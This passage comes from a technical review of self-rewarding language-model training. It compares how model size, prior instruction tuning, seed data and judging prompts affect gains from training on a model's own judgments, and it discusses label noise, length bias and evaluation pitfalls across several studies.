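Win rates don't measure how much improvement was available. Qi and colleagues could measure this because they worked mainly with Knights and Knaves puzzles, which have a single solution that a program can check. Each puzzle gives statements by a group of people, and the task is to work out which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that both of them are knights. If B were a knight, A would be a knight too, but then A's statement would be false. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. A group of $n$ people has $2^n$ possible combinations of roles, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight, and an answer counts as correct only if every role is right.

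The team used instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. By default, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and then judged each answer correct or incorrect 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, an answer was labeled correct if at least 60% of its votes (10 of 16) were "correct", and incorrect if at least 60% were "incorrect". Answers that met neither condition were discarded. The model then trained with DPO on preference pairs, each made up of one answer labeled correct and one labeled incorrect. Raising the threshold generally gives cleaner labels but fewer of them.

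The size comparison covers a single training round. The models trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the test included puzzles with up to eight. As a baseline, the team also trained each model on oracle labels, which came from checking its answers against the known solutions. In another variant, multi-turn revision, the judge gave written feedback and the model revised its answer, for up to four rounds. Each training pair in this variant consisted of an answer the judge rejected and the revision it accepted.

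| Accuracy on all test puzzles | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 5.7% | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Threshold 0.6 | 5.6% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 6.5% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 8.4% | 39.7% | 47.5% |
| Multi-turn revision | 7.8% | 42.2% | 52.8% |
| Oracle labels | 12.5% | 46.6% | 53.6% |

The 1B model got worse at three of the four thresholds. At the fourth it gained 0.6 points, which is about how much its score varied between repeated tests. The 4B model improved at every threshold. The 12B model improved at three, but its score did not change at 0.8, probably because such a strict threshold left too few pairs.

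### How much of the possible gain each size captured

Dividing each gain by the gain from oracle labels gives the share of the possible improvement achieved with the self-judge. For the 4B model at a threshold of 0.6, that share is 62% (9.7 of 15.6 points).

| Share of the oracle gain | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four thresholds | 13% | 62% | 59% |
| Average over the four thresholds | −27% | 55% | 27% |
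| Multi-turn revision | 0% | 72% | 87% |

The first row makes the results look better than they would be in practice, because it uses thresholds chosen for each size after seeing the test scores. Someone training a model without known answers could not do that. With a threshold of 0.6, which was best for the other two models, the 1B model would have lost 2.2 points. Averaging over the thresholds removes this advantage, and the 12B model then captures only half the share that the 4B model does.

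Revision is the only method whose share rises with every increase in model size. Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models give better feedback and use it better, so the gap to oracle training closes as models grow. The evidence for the last increase, to 12B, is weak. The 12B model could gain only 6.1 points from oracle labels, and its scores had standard deviations of up to 1 point, so a small change in any score would shift the share considerably.

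The team also suggests that the loop needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before the judge's signal outweighs its noise. No Gemma model started between 7.8% and 31.0%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 17.3%, partly fills the gap. It reached 19.4% with its own labels and would have reached 30.6% with oracle labels, so it captured about 16% of the possible gain. It has more parameters than the 4B Gemma model but gained far less from the loop. Across these four models, starting accuracy on the task seems to predict success better than size does.

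### Why the 1B model failed

The 1B model, the smallest, started at 7.8%, barely better than chance. Guessing every role at random would score about 7.1% on average over groups of two to eight people. Many of the model's correct answers were probably lucky, and training on a preference pair that rewards a lucky answer reinforces reasoning that will fail on other puzzles. This may be why oracle labels raised its score only to 12.5%. They didn't help on puzzles with six to eight people.

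The 1B model could also barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones when acting as a judge. Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to training puzzles. The 4B model accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the incorrect ones, while the 1B model accepted 16 and 15.

These counts give a rough estimate of label quality if we assume that the model judges a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle independently. The 1B model then labels the pair correctly with probability 0.32 × 0.70, or about 22%, and reverses the labels with probability 0.30 × 0.68, or about 20%. Otherwise both answers get the same verdict and no pair results. About 52% of its labelled pairs are therefore correct, compared with about 60% for the 4B model. In the earlier calculation of label noise, these accuracies give preference strengths of 0.09 and 0.40. With only fifty answers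 of each kind, the 4B model's margin of five answers could be partly chance, but its gains from training suggest that the signal was real.

The team mainly blames low recall. Recall, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, was 52% for the 4B model and 32% for the 1B model. In this recipe, a rejected correct answer is lost as a good example and can also enter a pair as the bad one.

Training raised the 4B model's accuracy as a judge on the 100 answers from 55% to 72%, mostly because it became better at rejecting incorrect answers. The 1B model's accuracy rose from 51% to 57%. By the same rough estimate, about two thirds of the 1B model's pairs would now be right, a larger share than for the 4B model before training. A second round might therefore have helped the 1B model more than the first did, but Qi and colleagues report repeated rounds only for the 4B model.

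Revision failed for a related reason. In a single revision step based on feedback, the 4B model corrected 27 of 100 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. The 1B model introduced about as many errors as it fixed, especially on harder puzzles.

### A much smaller model that improved

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, report gains even in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They applied one recipe in mathematics, science and programming to Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 4B and 8B, which Alibaba had already trained to reason. Each model received questions without answers, wrote several solutions to each and checked every solution in three stages, for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. A solution had to win every vote at every stage, which meant 15 approvals with five votes per stage, the setting that worked best for the 4B model in mathematics. The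 model then trained to imitate the accepted solutions, with no rejected ones for contrast.

All three models improved in all three subjects. The 4B model gained the most, followed by the 8B model, while the 0.6B model's gains were smaller and less consistent. Lee and Liang report that the 4B model gained 16.7 points in mathematics, but this equals the sum of its gains on two competitions, 10.0 points on AIME 2026 and 6.7 on HMMT. The average gain is about 8 points.

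The contrast with the 1B Gemma model is probably due in part to the training Alibaba had already given the Qwen model. The recipe is also less affected by a weak judge's mistakes. When a strict filter discards a correct solution, it wastes only the computation spent on it, whereas in the puzzle experiment the same mistake could mark a correct answer as the worse one in a pair. A strict filter works only if enough solutions pass it, and Lee and Liang found that requiring more votes could hurt when the model had written few solutions per question.

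Qi and colleagues point to other work that improved models as small as 1.5B and 3B. They "do not find a clear consensus" on whether larger or smaller models are better suited to self-improvement, and they suspect that the answer depends on the subject and the model family. That is hard to dispute, and the 1B failure shows only what happened to one model on a task it couldn't do.

### How much judging improves with size

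Accuracy at judging which answer people prefer hardly rises with model size. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5 models trained to make this judgment. Averaged over three datasets, the 0.5B model picked the preferred answer 62.5% of the time, and the 7B model, with fourteen times as many parameters, did so 65.7% of the time. If small models failed mainly because they judge badly, accuracy should rise more clearly with size.

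De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a partly similar pattern. They asked two Gemma 4 models, which they call 4B and 31B, to choose the better of two short arguments in 15,000 pairs that people had already rated. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and a judgment counted only if the model chose the same argument both times. When their choices were consistent, the small model agreed with people 78.5% of the time and the large one 80.4%. But the small model chose inconsistently on 33.5% of the pairs, compared with 10.7% for the large one. Most of these failures occurred because the model's preference changed when the order was reversed.

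Settling the undecided pairs by coin toss would give an overall accuracy of about 69% for the small model and 77% for the large one. Dropping them would make accuracy nearly equal, and the small model would just supply fewer pairs. A loop that checks for consistency could therefore get fairly clean labels from a small judge, but it would need more computation. In a related method that uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their 4B model on its own verdicts and counted flips as ties. Training left the model's accuracy unchanged on the pairs it could decide both before and after, but raised the undecided share to 47.3%.

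A judge model's size matters more when checking an answer takes the same skill as finding it. Judging a logic puzzle requires working through the logic, while a judge of two arguments or two chat answers can often rely on general impressions. Qi and colleagues compared verdicts from Gemma 3 models with reference labels for 60 questions per subject. On logic puzzles, the 4B model was right 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the wording of the judging prompt, and the 27B model 68% to 90%. On ordinary mathematics problems, the 4B model was right 81% to 89% of the time and the 27B model 90% to 94%.

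This makes the Llama results harder to explain. Wang and colleagues trained their models to answer general requests, where judging accuracy seems to depend little on size. Yet the 3B model gained almost nothing, while the 8B model's win rate more than doubled. The researchers did not report judging accuracy at each size. The 3B model may have been an unusually bad judge, or its answers may have been too similar or too poor to teach it much.

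### Two sizes with a program as the grader

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) removed the judge as a factor by having a program grade the answers. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models of 3B and 7B parameters on programming problems. The model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Lin trained the models with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that makes rewarded answers more likely. Training ran in ten blocks of 20 steps, each starting from the result of the one before, and Lin repeated the whole sequence five times at each size.

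The 3B model ended with 4.9% of its solutions passing and the 7B model with 11.8%. Lin then switched to GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to the others for the same problem. That raised the 7B model to 20.7% but the 3B model only to 6.8%. So the larger model still did better with an error-free grader, and GRPO widened the gap.

However, these are final scores rather than gains, and the larger model probably started higher. The untrained 7B model scored 25.0%, more than it did after ten blocks with either method. Within a block, the pass rate typically rose and then fell, even with correct labels. Lin attributes the fall to continued training that narrowed the model to a few brittle ways of earning the reward. Stopping each block shortly after the point where the previous block had peaked raised the 7B model's final score under REINFORCE to 22.2%, still below its untrained score.

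The measurements are too unstable to support much more than that. During training, each step's pass rate came from a single randomly chosen problem, so part of the rise and fall is due to which problem was chosen. After five blocks of REINFORCE, the 7B model scored 12.3% in one evaluation and 41.5% in another that used different problems. An untrained 32B model scored lower on the second set, at 34.2%, so it is not clear that training harmed the 7B model.

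The oracle runs on the puzzles test the same question more cleanly, because a program labelled the answers at every size and the starting scores are known. Oracle labels added 4.7 points for the 1B model, 15.6 for the 4B and 6.1 for the 12B. The starting model evidently matters even with a perfect judge. The 1B model wrote too few answers that were right for good reasons, while the 12B model already solved most of its training puzzles and had less to gain.

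### What changes along with size

Gains are hard to compare across sizes in any of these experiments because models that start with higher scores have less room to improve. The 12B Gemma model started at 77.7% on the easiest puzzles, so it couldn't repeat the 4B model's gains there, however well it judged answers. Dividing by the gain from oracle labels corrects for this, but the oracle run can only choose among answers that the model wrote. Revision could in principle beat this kind of oracle, since it adds answers that the first attempts did not contain. On puzzles with six to eight people, the 12B model scored 27.5% with its revised answers and 27.0% with oracle labels on unrevised answers, a difference within the noise.

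Experiments that vary model size also rarely change size alone. Qi and colleagues used a learning rate three times as high for the 1B model as for the 12B model. This is normal because a setting that suits one size can ruin another, but it means the 1B model's losses could be partly due to its settings. Developers may also have tuned models of different sizes by different amounts, even within one family.

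The most serious problem is that a larger model usually both writes and judges better, so a sweep over model size can't show which ability produced a gain. An experiment could separate them by having each size judge the answers of every size, including its own. With the three Llama models this would take nine training runs, and Wang and colleagues have already done the three in which each model judges itself. If the 3B model improved with the 70B model as its judge, its own judging would have been the obstacle, and if it still failed, its writing would have been. The oracle runs on the puzzles come closest to this experiment, because they pair writers of three sizes with one perfect judge. Wang and colleagues did try other judges, but only with the 8B model.

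## Experiments that vary prior instruction tuning

A test of prior tuning should keep the model's size fixed and change only how much tuning it has had. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They ran the ordinary self-rewarding loop for three rounds from two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

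### One 7B model with light and heavy tuning

The team made the lightly tuned version by training the base model on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with answers generated by an older OpenAI model, and on the 1,030 examples in LIMA, a hand-picked dataset. The heavily tuned version was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its maker had already trained to follow instructions.

Both versions also trained on about 2,000 grading examples. The team made these by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct score pairs of Open Assistant answers and keeping the gradings in which the preferred answer scored higher. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 Alpaca prompts, scored them with the five-point prompt from the original experiment, and trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.0.

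| Starting model | Measure | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly tuned | Length-controlled win rate | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% |
| Lightly tuned | Uncorrected win rate | 6.35% | 7.33% | 7.58% | 7.22% |
| Lightly tuned | Average answer length (characters) | 965 | 1,027 | 1,125 | 1,192 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate | 23.52% | 26.74% | 24.82% | 24.01% |
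| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Uncorrected win rate | 16.14% | 26.09% | 27.20% | 28.44% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Average answer length (characters) | 1,549 | 1,916 | 2,446 | 2,871 |

Correcting the win rate for answer length removes most of the apparent effect of prior tuning. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained 12.3 points in uncorrected win rate and the lightly tuned version gained 0.9, but with the length correction the gains over three rounds were 0.5 and 0.1 points. Between rounds 1 and 3, Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers grew by half in length, and its uncorrected win rate rose by 2.4 points while its length-controlled win rate fell by 2.7. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the loop may produce a "false improvement" because the evaluator favours long answers.

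Both versions improved in round 1 by the corrected measure, by 3.2 points for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.9 for the lightly tuned model. These gains are small relative to the noise, since the standard error of a 24% win rate over 805 prompts is about 1.5 points. Zhou and colleagues also made a second seed model from Mistral-7B-Instruct using a different kind of grading example, and it scored 22.06%, compared with 23.52% for the first. The difference between the two round 1 gains could therefore easily be chance.

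Response length may also account for part of the gain in the original 70B run, whose win rates weren't corrected for length. It probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since the 70B model in the size sweep gained 15.6 points with the correction.

### How well the two versions judged

Zhou and colleagues suspect that a weak model's judgments are too unreliable for it to train on. They tested this on the ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. Excluding pairs that the judge scored equally, the lightly tuned model chose the better answer about 50% of the time, and Mistral-7B-Instruct about 60%. According to the label-noise formula, training on judgments this accurate teaches preference strengths of 0 and 0.41, so the formula predicts the lightly tuned model's failure to improve.

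Another measurement by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the labels were nearly random. After each round of training on the base Mistral model, they had the new model judge the previous round's pairs and compared its verdicts with the preferences that training had built into its probabilities. The two disagreed on 48% to 50% of the pairs. Since DPO moves the probabilities towards the labels, Zhou and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to differences between the new model's verdicts and the old one's.

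Two independent judges with accuracy $p$ agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is 50% at chance, 52% at 60% accuracy and about 66% at the original seed model's 78.7%. The observed agreement was 50% to 52%, as expected from independent judges with only 50% to 60% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the newer judge may have improved and corrected earlier mistakes, but its accuracy on RewardBench makes that unlikely.

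The result for Mistral-7B-Instruct is harder to explain, because a judge with 60% accuracy should provide some useful training signal. Its mistakes may have favoured longer answers, like those of the length-biased judge described earlier. The 85% growth in answer length is consistent with this, although Zhou and colleagues didn't measure this judge's length bias.

Mistral-7B-Instruct also gave more tied scores when judging its own answers, leaving 9,200 usable pairs over three rounds, compared with 10,930 for the lightly tuned model. More tuning may make a model's answers more uniformly good, which would make them harder to separate on a five-point scale.

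### A Mistral 7B model that doubled its score

Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they ran the ordinary loop on a lightly tuned Mistral 7B. Its length-controlled win rate went from 12.72% to 17.98%, 18.97%, 26.15% and 25.48% over four rounds, and its uncorrected win rate more than tripled, from 8.45% to 27.58%. The two experiments used the same kind of model and a similar amount of tuning, but they differed in many other ways.

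| | Zhou and colleagues, lightly tuned model | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 10.65% to 10.74% in three rounds | 12.72% to 25.48% in four rounds |
| Model version | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Mistral-7B, version not stated |
| Instruction seed data | 5,000 Alpaca and 1,030 LIMA examples | 5,000 highly rated answers from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback |
| Evaluation seed data | 2,000 gradings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,871 examples with gradings by GPT-4o |
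| Filter on the gradings | Preferred answer must score higher | Scores must rank the answers as the dataset did |
| Prompts per round | 4,000 from Alpaca | 5,000 from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback |
| Answers per prompt | 4 | 7 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Passes over the pairs in each round of DPO | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator on AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o |

No study has isolated any of these differences, so the cause of the gap is a matter of judgment. The evaluator is an obvious possible cause, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because both teams used GPT-4o on MT-Bench and the score of Zhou and colleagues' model fell from 5.68 to 5.55 while that of Wang and colleagues' model rose from 5.28 to 5.68. This is weak evidence, since MT-Bench has only 80 questions and Zhou and colleagues' own lightly tuned seed models, which differed at most in their grading examples,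 scored from 5.39 to 5.68.

The evaluation seed data could matter a lot. GPT-4o is a stronger grader than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so the model may have learned to judge better from its examples. Wang and colleagues also drew their examples from the 2,000 UltraFeedback items whose scores varied most, where good and bad answers should be easiest to tell apart. If these examples raised the self-judge's accuracy well above chance, the label-noise formula would predict a large difference in how much the model could learn from DPO. Wang and colleagues did not report judging accuracy, so this is a guess.

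Their model also had more varied answers to choose from. At a temperature of 1.0, a model samples from its own probabilities, and lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. If a model writes a good answer 5% of the time, sampling seven answers instead of four raises the share of prompts with both a good and a bad answer from 19% to 30%. A higher temperature should further widen the contrast between answers, though it also produces more bad ones.

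The remaining differences seem less important to me than these, but the instruction seed data and the model version could both have contributed.

### Gains at 7B and 8B in three studies

A baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) makes some of these explanations less likely. Wu, Yuan and colleagues ran a nearly ordinary self-rewarding loop on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Because Meta had already tuned this model, the researchers skipped the instruction seed data and trained it only on the original experiment's evaluation seed data. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% to 26.93%, 30.38%, 34.87% and 35.49% after successive rounds.

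This baseline differs slightly from the ordinary loop because the team added measures against length bias. In round 1, they dropped pairs whose preferred answer was longer than 2,500 characters. In round 4, they chose the shorter answer when the two top scores were close. Neither measure applied in rounds 2 and 3, when the model made most of its gain, and a version of round 4 without the shorter-answer rule still reached 34.68%. The average answer grew only from 1,943 to 2,005 characters, so length can't explain the improvement.

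Scores on other benchmarks rose less. The Arena-Hard score rose from 24.2% to 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about 2 points, and the MT-Bench score rose from 7.94 to 8.03. Wu and colleagues found that their training prompts resembled AlpacaEval's more than Arena-Hard's, which may be why the gain was largest on AlpacaEval.

The table below puts this baseline next to the Mistral runs and the other lightly tuned models of this size.

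| Starting model | Prior tuning | Experiment | Seed model | Last round | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Light | Zhou and colleagues | 10.65% | 10.74% | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Light | Wang and colleagues | 12.72% | 25.48% | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Light | Wang and colleagues | 8.73% | 19.92% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Light | Wang and colleagues | 11.45% | 21.53% | 10.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | By its maker | Zhou and colleagues | 23.52% | 24.01% | 0.5 |
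| Llama 3 8B Instruct | By its maker | Wu and colleagues | 25.47% | 35.49% | 10.0 |

The gains depend much more on who ran the experiment than on how much tuning the model had already received. Zhou and colleagues' two models gained almost nothing, while the other four gained 10 to 13 points each. This suggests that some detail of the recipe matters more than prior tuning, at least at this size.

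GPT-4o probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the evaluator and took their grading examples from a tuned Llama 2 70B, and their model still gained 10 points. Like Wang and colleagues, they sampled seven answers per prompt, while Zhou and colleagues sampled four. They also used a temperature of 0.8 instead of Zhou and colleagues' 0.7. The number and variety of answers are the best remaining explanation, but Yuan and colleagues used the same sampling settings as Zhou and colleagues, and their win rate doubled. Perhaps four answers are enough for a 70B model, or perhaps much of that gain came from longer answers, since the win rate was not corrected for length.

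### A judge that stayed mediocre

Judging accuracy doesn't explain the difference between these experiments either. On human-written answers from Open Assistant, Wu and colleagues' 8B seed model agreed with the human rankings 63.2% of the time, and after four rounds it agreed 61.5% of the time. The original 70B seed model scored 78.7% on the same kind of data. The 8B model still gained 10 points of win rate, although its judging was mediocre and did not improve.

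Wu and colleagues also tested the self-judge on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4 as the standard. They took 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders. The seed model agreed with GPT-4 on 51.5% of these pairs, counting ties as half right, which is about chance. When it picked the best and worst of seven answers, as it does in the loop, agreement rose to 61.7%. That is about as accurate as it was on human-written answers, so the difficulty of judging the model's own similar answers and the advantage of comparing only the extremes roughly cancelled out.

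Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved with a judge that was right about 60% of the time, but Mistral-7B-Instruct did not improve with a judge of similar accuracy. The two accuracies were measured on different pairs, so they aren't strictly comparable, but an accuracy of around 60% seems compatible with either outcome.

### Falling scores on exam questions

In *CREAM*, a different team (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) got worse results than those from the size sweep, using Llama models of about the same size. They tuned a Llama 3 and a Llama 2 model on about 3,400 Open Assistant examples and tested them on four sets of multiple-choice questions and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

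They doubted that models this small could grade with a judging prompt, so their main baseline ranked five answers by likelihood. Answers ranked higher the more tuning had raised their probability relative to the initial model. They also ran the loop with an ordinary judging prompt, and its average accuracy fell from the first round.

The likelihood baseline got worse sooner on Llama 2, which started out weaker, than on Llama 3. Llama 2's average accuracy went from 49.4% for the seed model to 48.0% after round 1 and 40.1% after round 2. Llama 3's went from 80.2% to 81.0% after round 1 and 80.7% after round 2, then fell to 68.6% by round 5. The two models were about the same size, but they came from different generations and differed in pre-training as well as tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

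Both models were probably chat versions, and if so, heavy prior tuning evidently did not protect either one. Wang, He and colleagues don't say which versions they used in their description of the models, but their Llama 3 solved 78% of the GSM8K problems before they tuned it, while the lightly tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the size sweep solved only 53%.

The likelihood rankings were also unstable. The models before and after round 1 agreed on both the best and the worst of five answers for only 3% of prompts, while random choices would match for 5%. If the ranking changes this much after one round, later rounds are likely to undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

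These falling scores don't necessarily contradict the gains in chat win rates, because the tests measure different things. In the original 70B run, accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 57.5% to 53.1% while the chat win rate doubled, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Scores on such tests don't always fall, though. GSM8K accuracy barely changed in either of Zhou and colleagues' runs, and it rose from 53% to 55% for the Llama 3.1 8B model. Zhou and colleagues credit their small learning rate and training prompts that had little to do with these tests. Wang, He and colleagues trained on prompts from the datasets they tested on, used twice the learning rate, and ran the loop for more rounds.

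### Whether the loop needs an instruction-tuned model

Self-rewarding training probably works only for a model that has had some instruction tuning. All of the experiments described here tuned the model before round 1. However, this tuning can be very light. The original 70B run started from a base model and fewer than 5,000 seed examples, whereas Meta used more than a million human annotations to train Llama 2-Chat 70B.

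Yuan and colleagues also considered the grading examples optional, since instruction tuning alone gave their model some ability to judge. Llama 2-Chat generated their prompts, but the seed model generated and graded the answers.

The loop does not need a model that its maker has already tuned heavily. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, lightly tuned 7B and 8B Llama, Qwen and Mistral models all gained at least 10 points, about as much as Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained in the Meta-Rewarding baseline. Mistral-7B-Instruct gained almost nothing, even though its maker had tuned it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the loop may work less well on weaker starting models, but their clearest evidence for this is the win rate before correction for response length, which inflated it.

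Prior tuning gives a model a much higher starting score, and the loop may need several rounds to make up the difference. After four rounds, the lightly tuned Mistral 7B of Wang and colleagues had a length-controlled win rate of 25.48%, about the same as the 23.52% at which Zhou and colleagues' Mistral-7B-Instruct started. The lightly tuned Llama 3.1 8B reached 19.92%, still below the 22.92% that Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored before any self-rewarding training. These comparisons are rough because the evaluators differed, but they suggest that four successful rounds can raise a model's AlpacaEval score about as much as a maker's full instruction tuning does.

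## Experiments that vary the seed data

The original loop started from a base model and a few thousand seed examples, so those examples had to teach the model any writing and grading skills it lacked. Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop without the grading examples to measure their effect. Later teams varied the number of human preference labels at the start of the loop. Researchers have tested the instruction examples far less.

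### Grading examples that the model wrote itself

The instruction-tuned model wrote all 1,630 gradings in the original evaluation seed data, and human rankings served only to filter them. The examples therefore couldn't teach the model a way of judging that it lacked. They sharpened its grading by making it judge more often in the way that agreed with people.

The filter probably rejected most of the gradings. On held-out instructions, which had 2.85 ranked answers on average, the same model reproduced the complete human order only 10.1% of the time. If the filter required the complete order, it discarded about nine sets of gradings in ten. With a weaker model, more of the surviving gradings would have passed by luck. If the team had not also removed some of the 4s, the model would probably have learned that 4 is usually the right score.

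Training on these examples raised judging accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7%. The test set held only 541 graded answers to about 190 instructions, so the standard error is roughly 2 points, far smaller than this 13.6-point gain. The later rises during the loop, to 80.4% and then 81.7%, were each under 2 points, so they are weak evidence that self-rewarding training itself improved the judge.

Other measures of judging improved much less. The share of instructions with a completely correct order rose from 10.1% to 13.1%, about six more instructions, and the rank correlation with the human order rose from 0.25 to 0.28. These numbers are hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 78.7%. An order of three answers is wrong only if at least one of its three pairs is wrong, so if 21.3% of all pairs were wrong, at most 64% of the orders would be wrong and at least 36% would be completely correct. Most likely,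 the judge often gave two answers the same score and the accuracy figure excludes those ties. The figure would then still be right for the label-noise formula, since the loop also discards ties, but it would overstate how well the judge could rank an arbitrary pair.

Adding grading examples to the seed data barely changed how well the model answered. When GPT-4 compared the two models on 256 prompts, the one trained on both instructions and grading examples won 30.5% and the one trained on instructions alone won 30.9%, a difference of one prompt. Their MT-Bench scores were 6.78 and 6.85, respectively. The only large difference was on GSM8K's math problems, where the model with grading examples solved 60.3% and the other 50.7%. On eight other benchmarks they were within 2 points of each other. The grading examples train a model to reason in writing before it gives a number, which might carry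 over to arithmetic, but the two models scored almost the same on the math part of MT-Bench.

### The loop without grading examples

Yuan and colleagues also ran two rounds starting from the model trained only on instruction seed data. This loop used the same number of generated prompts as the main one but produced only 541 preference pairs in round 1, compared with 3,964, and 429 in round 2, compared with 6,942. The model didn't always write its score in the required format, and when it did, the score was usually 4. Responses with equal scores don't form a pair, so most prompts produced none.

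The models in this loop still improved on the instruction-tuned baseline, and they improved further in round 2. But they fell far behind the models from the main loop, which won 49.2% of comparisons with that baseline and lost 14.5% after round 1, and won 62.5% and lost 9.8% after round 2. The gap widened in the second round.

Bunched scores can quickly reduce the amount of usable data. Suppose each verdict is independently a 4 with probability $s$. With one verdict per answer, four answers all score 4 with probability $s^4$. The original team averaged three verdicts per answer, so all four averages are exactly 4 if all twelve verdicts are 4, which has probability $s^{12}$.

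| Share of verdicts that are 4 | Prompts with no pair, one verdict per answer | Prompts with no pair, three verdicts per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 7% |
| 90% | 66% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 89% |

At 95%, single verdicts would leave 81% of prompts without a pair, and averaging three verdicts would leave 54%. The real figure should lie between the two columns, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be similar and so break fewer ties than independent ones would.

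The pairs that survive are also worse. If each of the four answers gets three independent verdicts, and each verdict has a 95% chance of being a 4, about three quarters of the surviving prompts have a pair only because one of the twelve verdicts wasn't a 4. A single 3 makes an answer the worst of the four, and a single 5 makes it the best. If these exceptions are mostly sampling noise, the loop trains the model on differences that would not reappear if the judge scored the answers again.

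### More labels or better labels

Grading examples gave the loop both a more accurate judge and about seven times as many pairs in round 1, so it's unclear from this comparison which of the two produced the larger gains. Yuan and colleagues could have separated them by training on 541 randomly chosen pairs from the main loop, or by giving the weaker judge more prompts until it too had 3,964 pairs, but they report neither run.

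By Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for learning from noisy labels, a judge with 65.1% accuracy needs about 11 times as many pairs as a perfect judge, and a judge with 78.7% accuracy needs about 3 times as many. The higher accuracy is therefore equivalent to having 3.6 times as many pairs, while the actual number of pairs differs by a factor of 7.3, rising to 16 in round 2. This rough estimate suggests that the shortage of pairs did more damage than the errors in them, but it rests on an upper bound and on accuracies measured on human-written answers.

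A shortage of pairs is easier to fix than a judge that consistently prefers the wrong answer. A developer can get more pairs by generating more prompts, sampling more answers or collecting more verdicts, but none of these corrects the judge. Wu and colleagues, for example, sampled seven answers per prompt and eleven verdicts per answer.

Another experiment shows that label quality matters when the number of prompts is equal. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a 2B Gemma judge, a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. One version was more accurate than the other. Both labeled the same data, and the team used each set of labels to train a base Gemma 2B with one round of DPO. The base model scored 1.41 on MT-Bench. Training on the weaker judge's labels raised the score to 1.76, and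 training on the stronger judge's labels raised it to 2.29. These scores are very low for a chat model, but the two runs differ only in the labels.

### The wording of the judging prompt

Changing the prompt affected judging accuracy more than adding the evaluation seed data did. Switching from the older prompt to the additive one raised accuracy from 26.6% to 65.1%, or 38.5 points, while adding the seed data raised it by 13.6 points.

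The older prompt came from work that used a model to select training examples derived from web pages. Several of its five grades mix the quality of a text with its apparent source. For example, a 3 is for a helpful answer that reads like a blog post or search result instead of an assistant's reply. This may work better for sorting web text than for ranking answers that volunteers wrote in the role of an assistant. However, the additive prompt kept some of this language, and Yuan and colleagues think the older version failed because the model had to treat grading as one multiple-choice question and couldn't easily break it into parts.

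The judge was not reliably reversing the human order, since the rank correlation was only −0.18, although its accuracy of 26.6% looks far worse than guessing. It matched the complete human order for 1.1% of instructions, or about two of them. Many ties would explain both the low accuracy and the weak correlation, since a judge that gives most answers the same score ranks few pairs either correctly or in reverse.

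The 65.1% may be slightly too high, because the team tried several prompts before choosing this one and the published comparison uses the same test examples as the later accuracy figures. They also didn't run the loop with the older prompt, so it's unknown how much of the final gain depended on the wording. By the label-noise formula, a judge that misranked most of the pairs it scored differently would have trained the model in the wrong direction.

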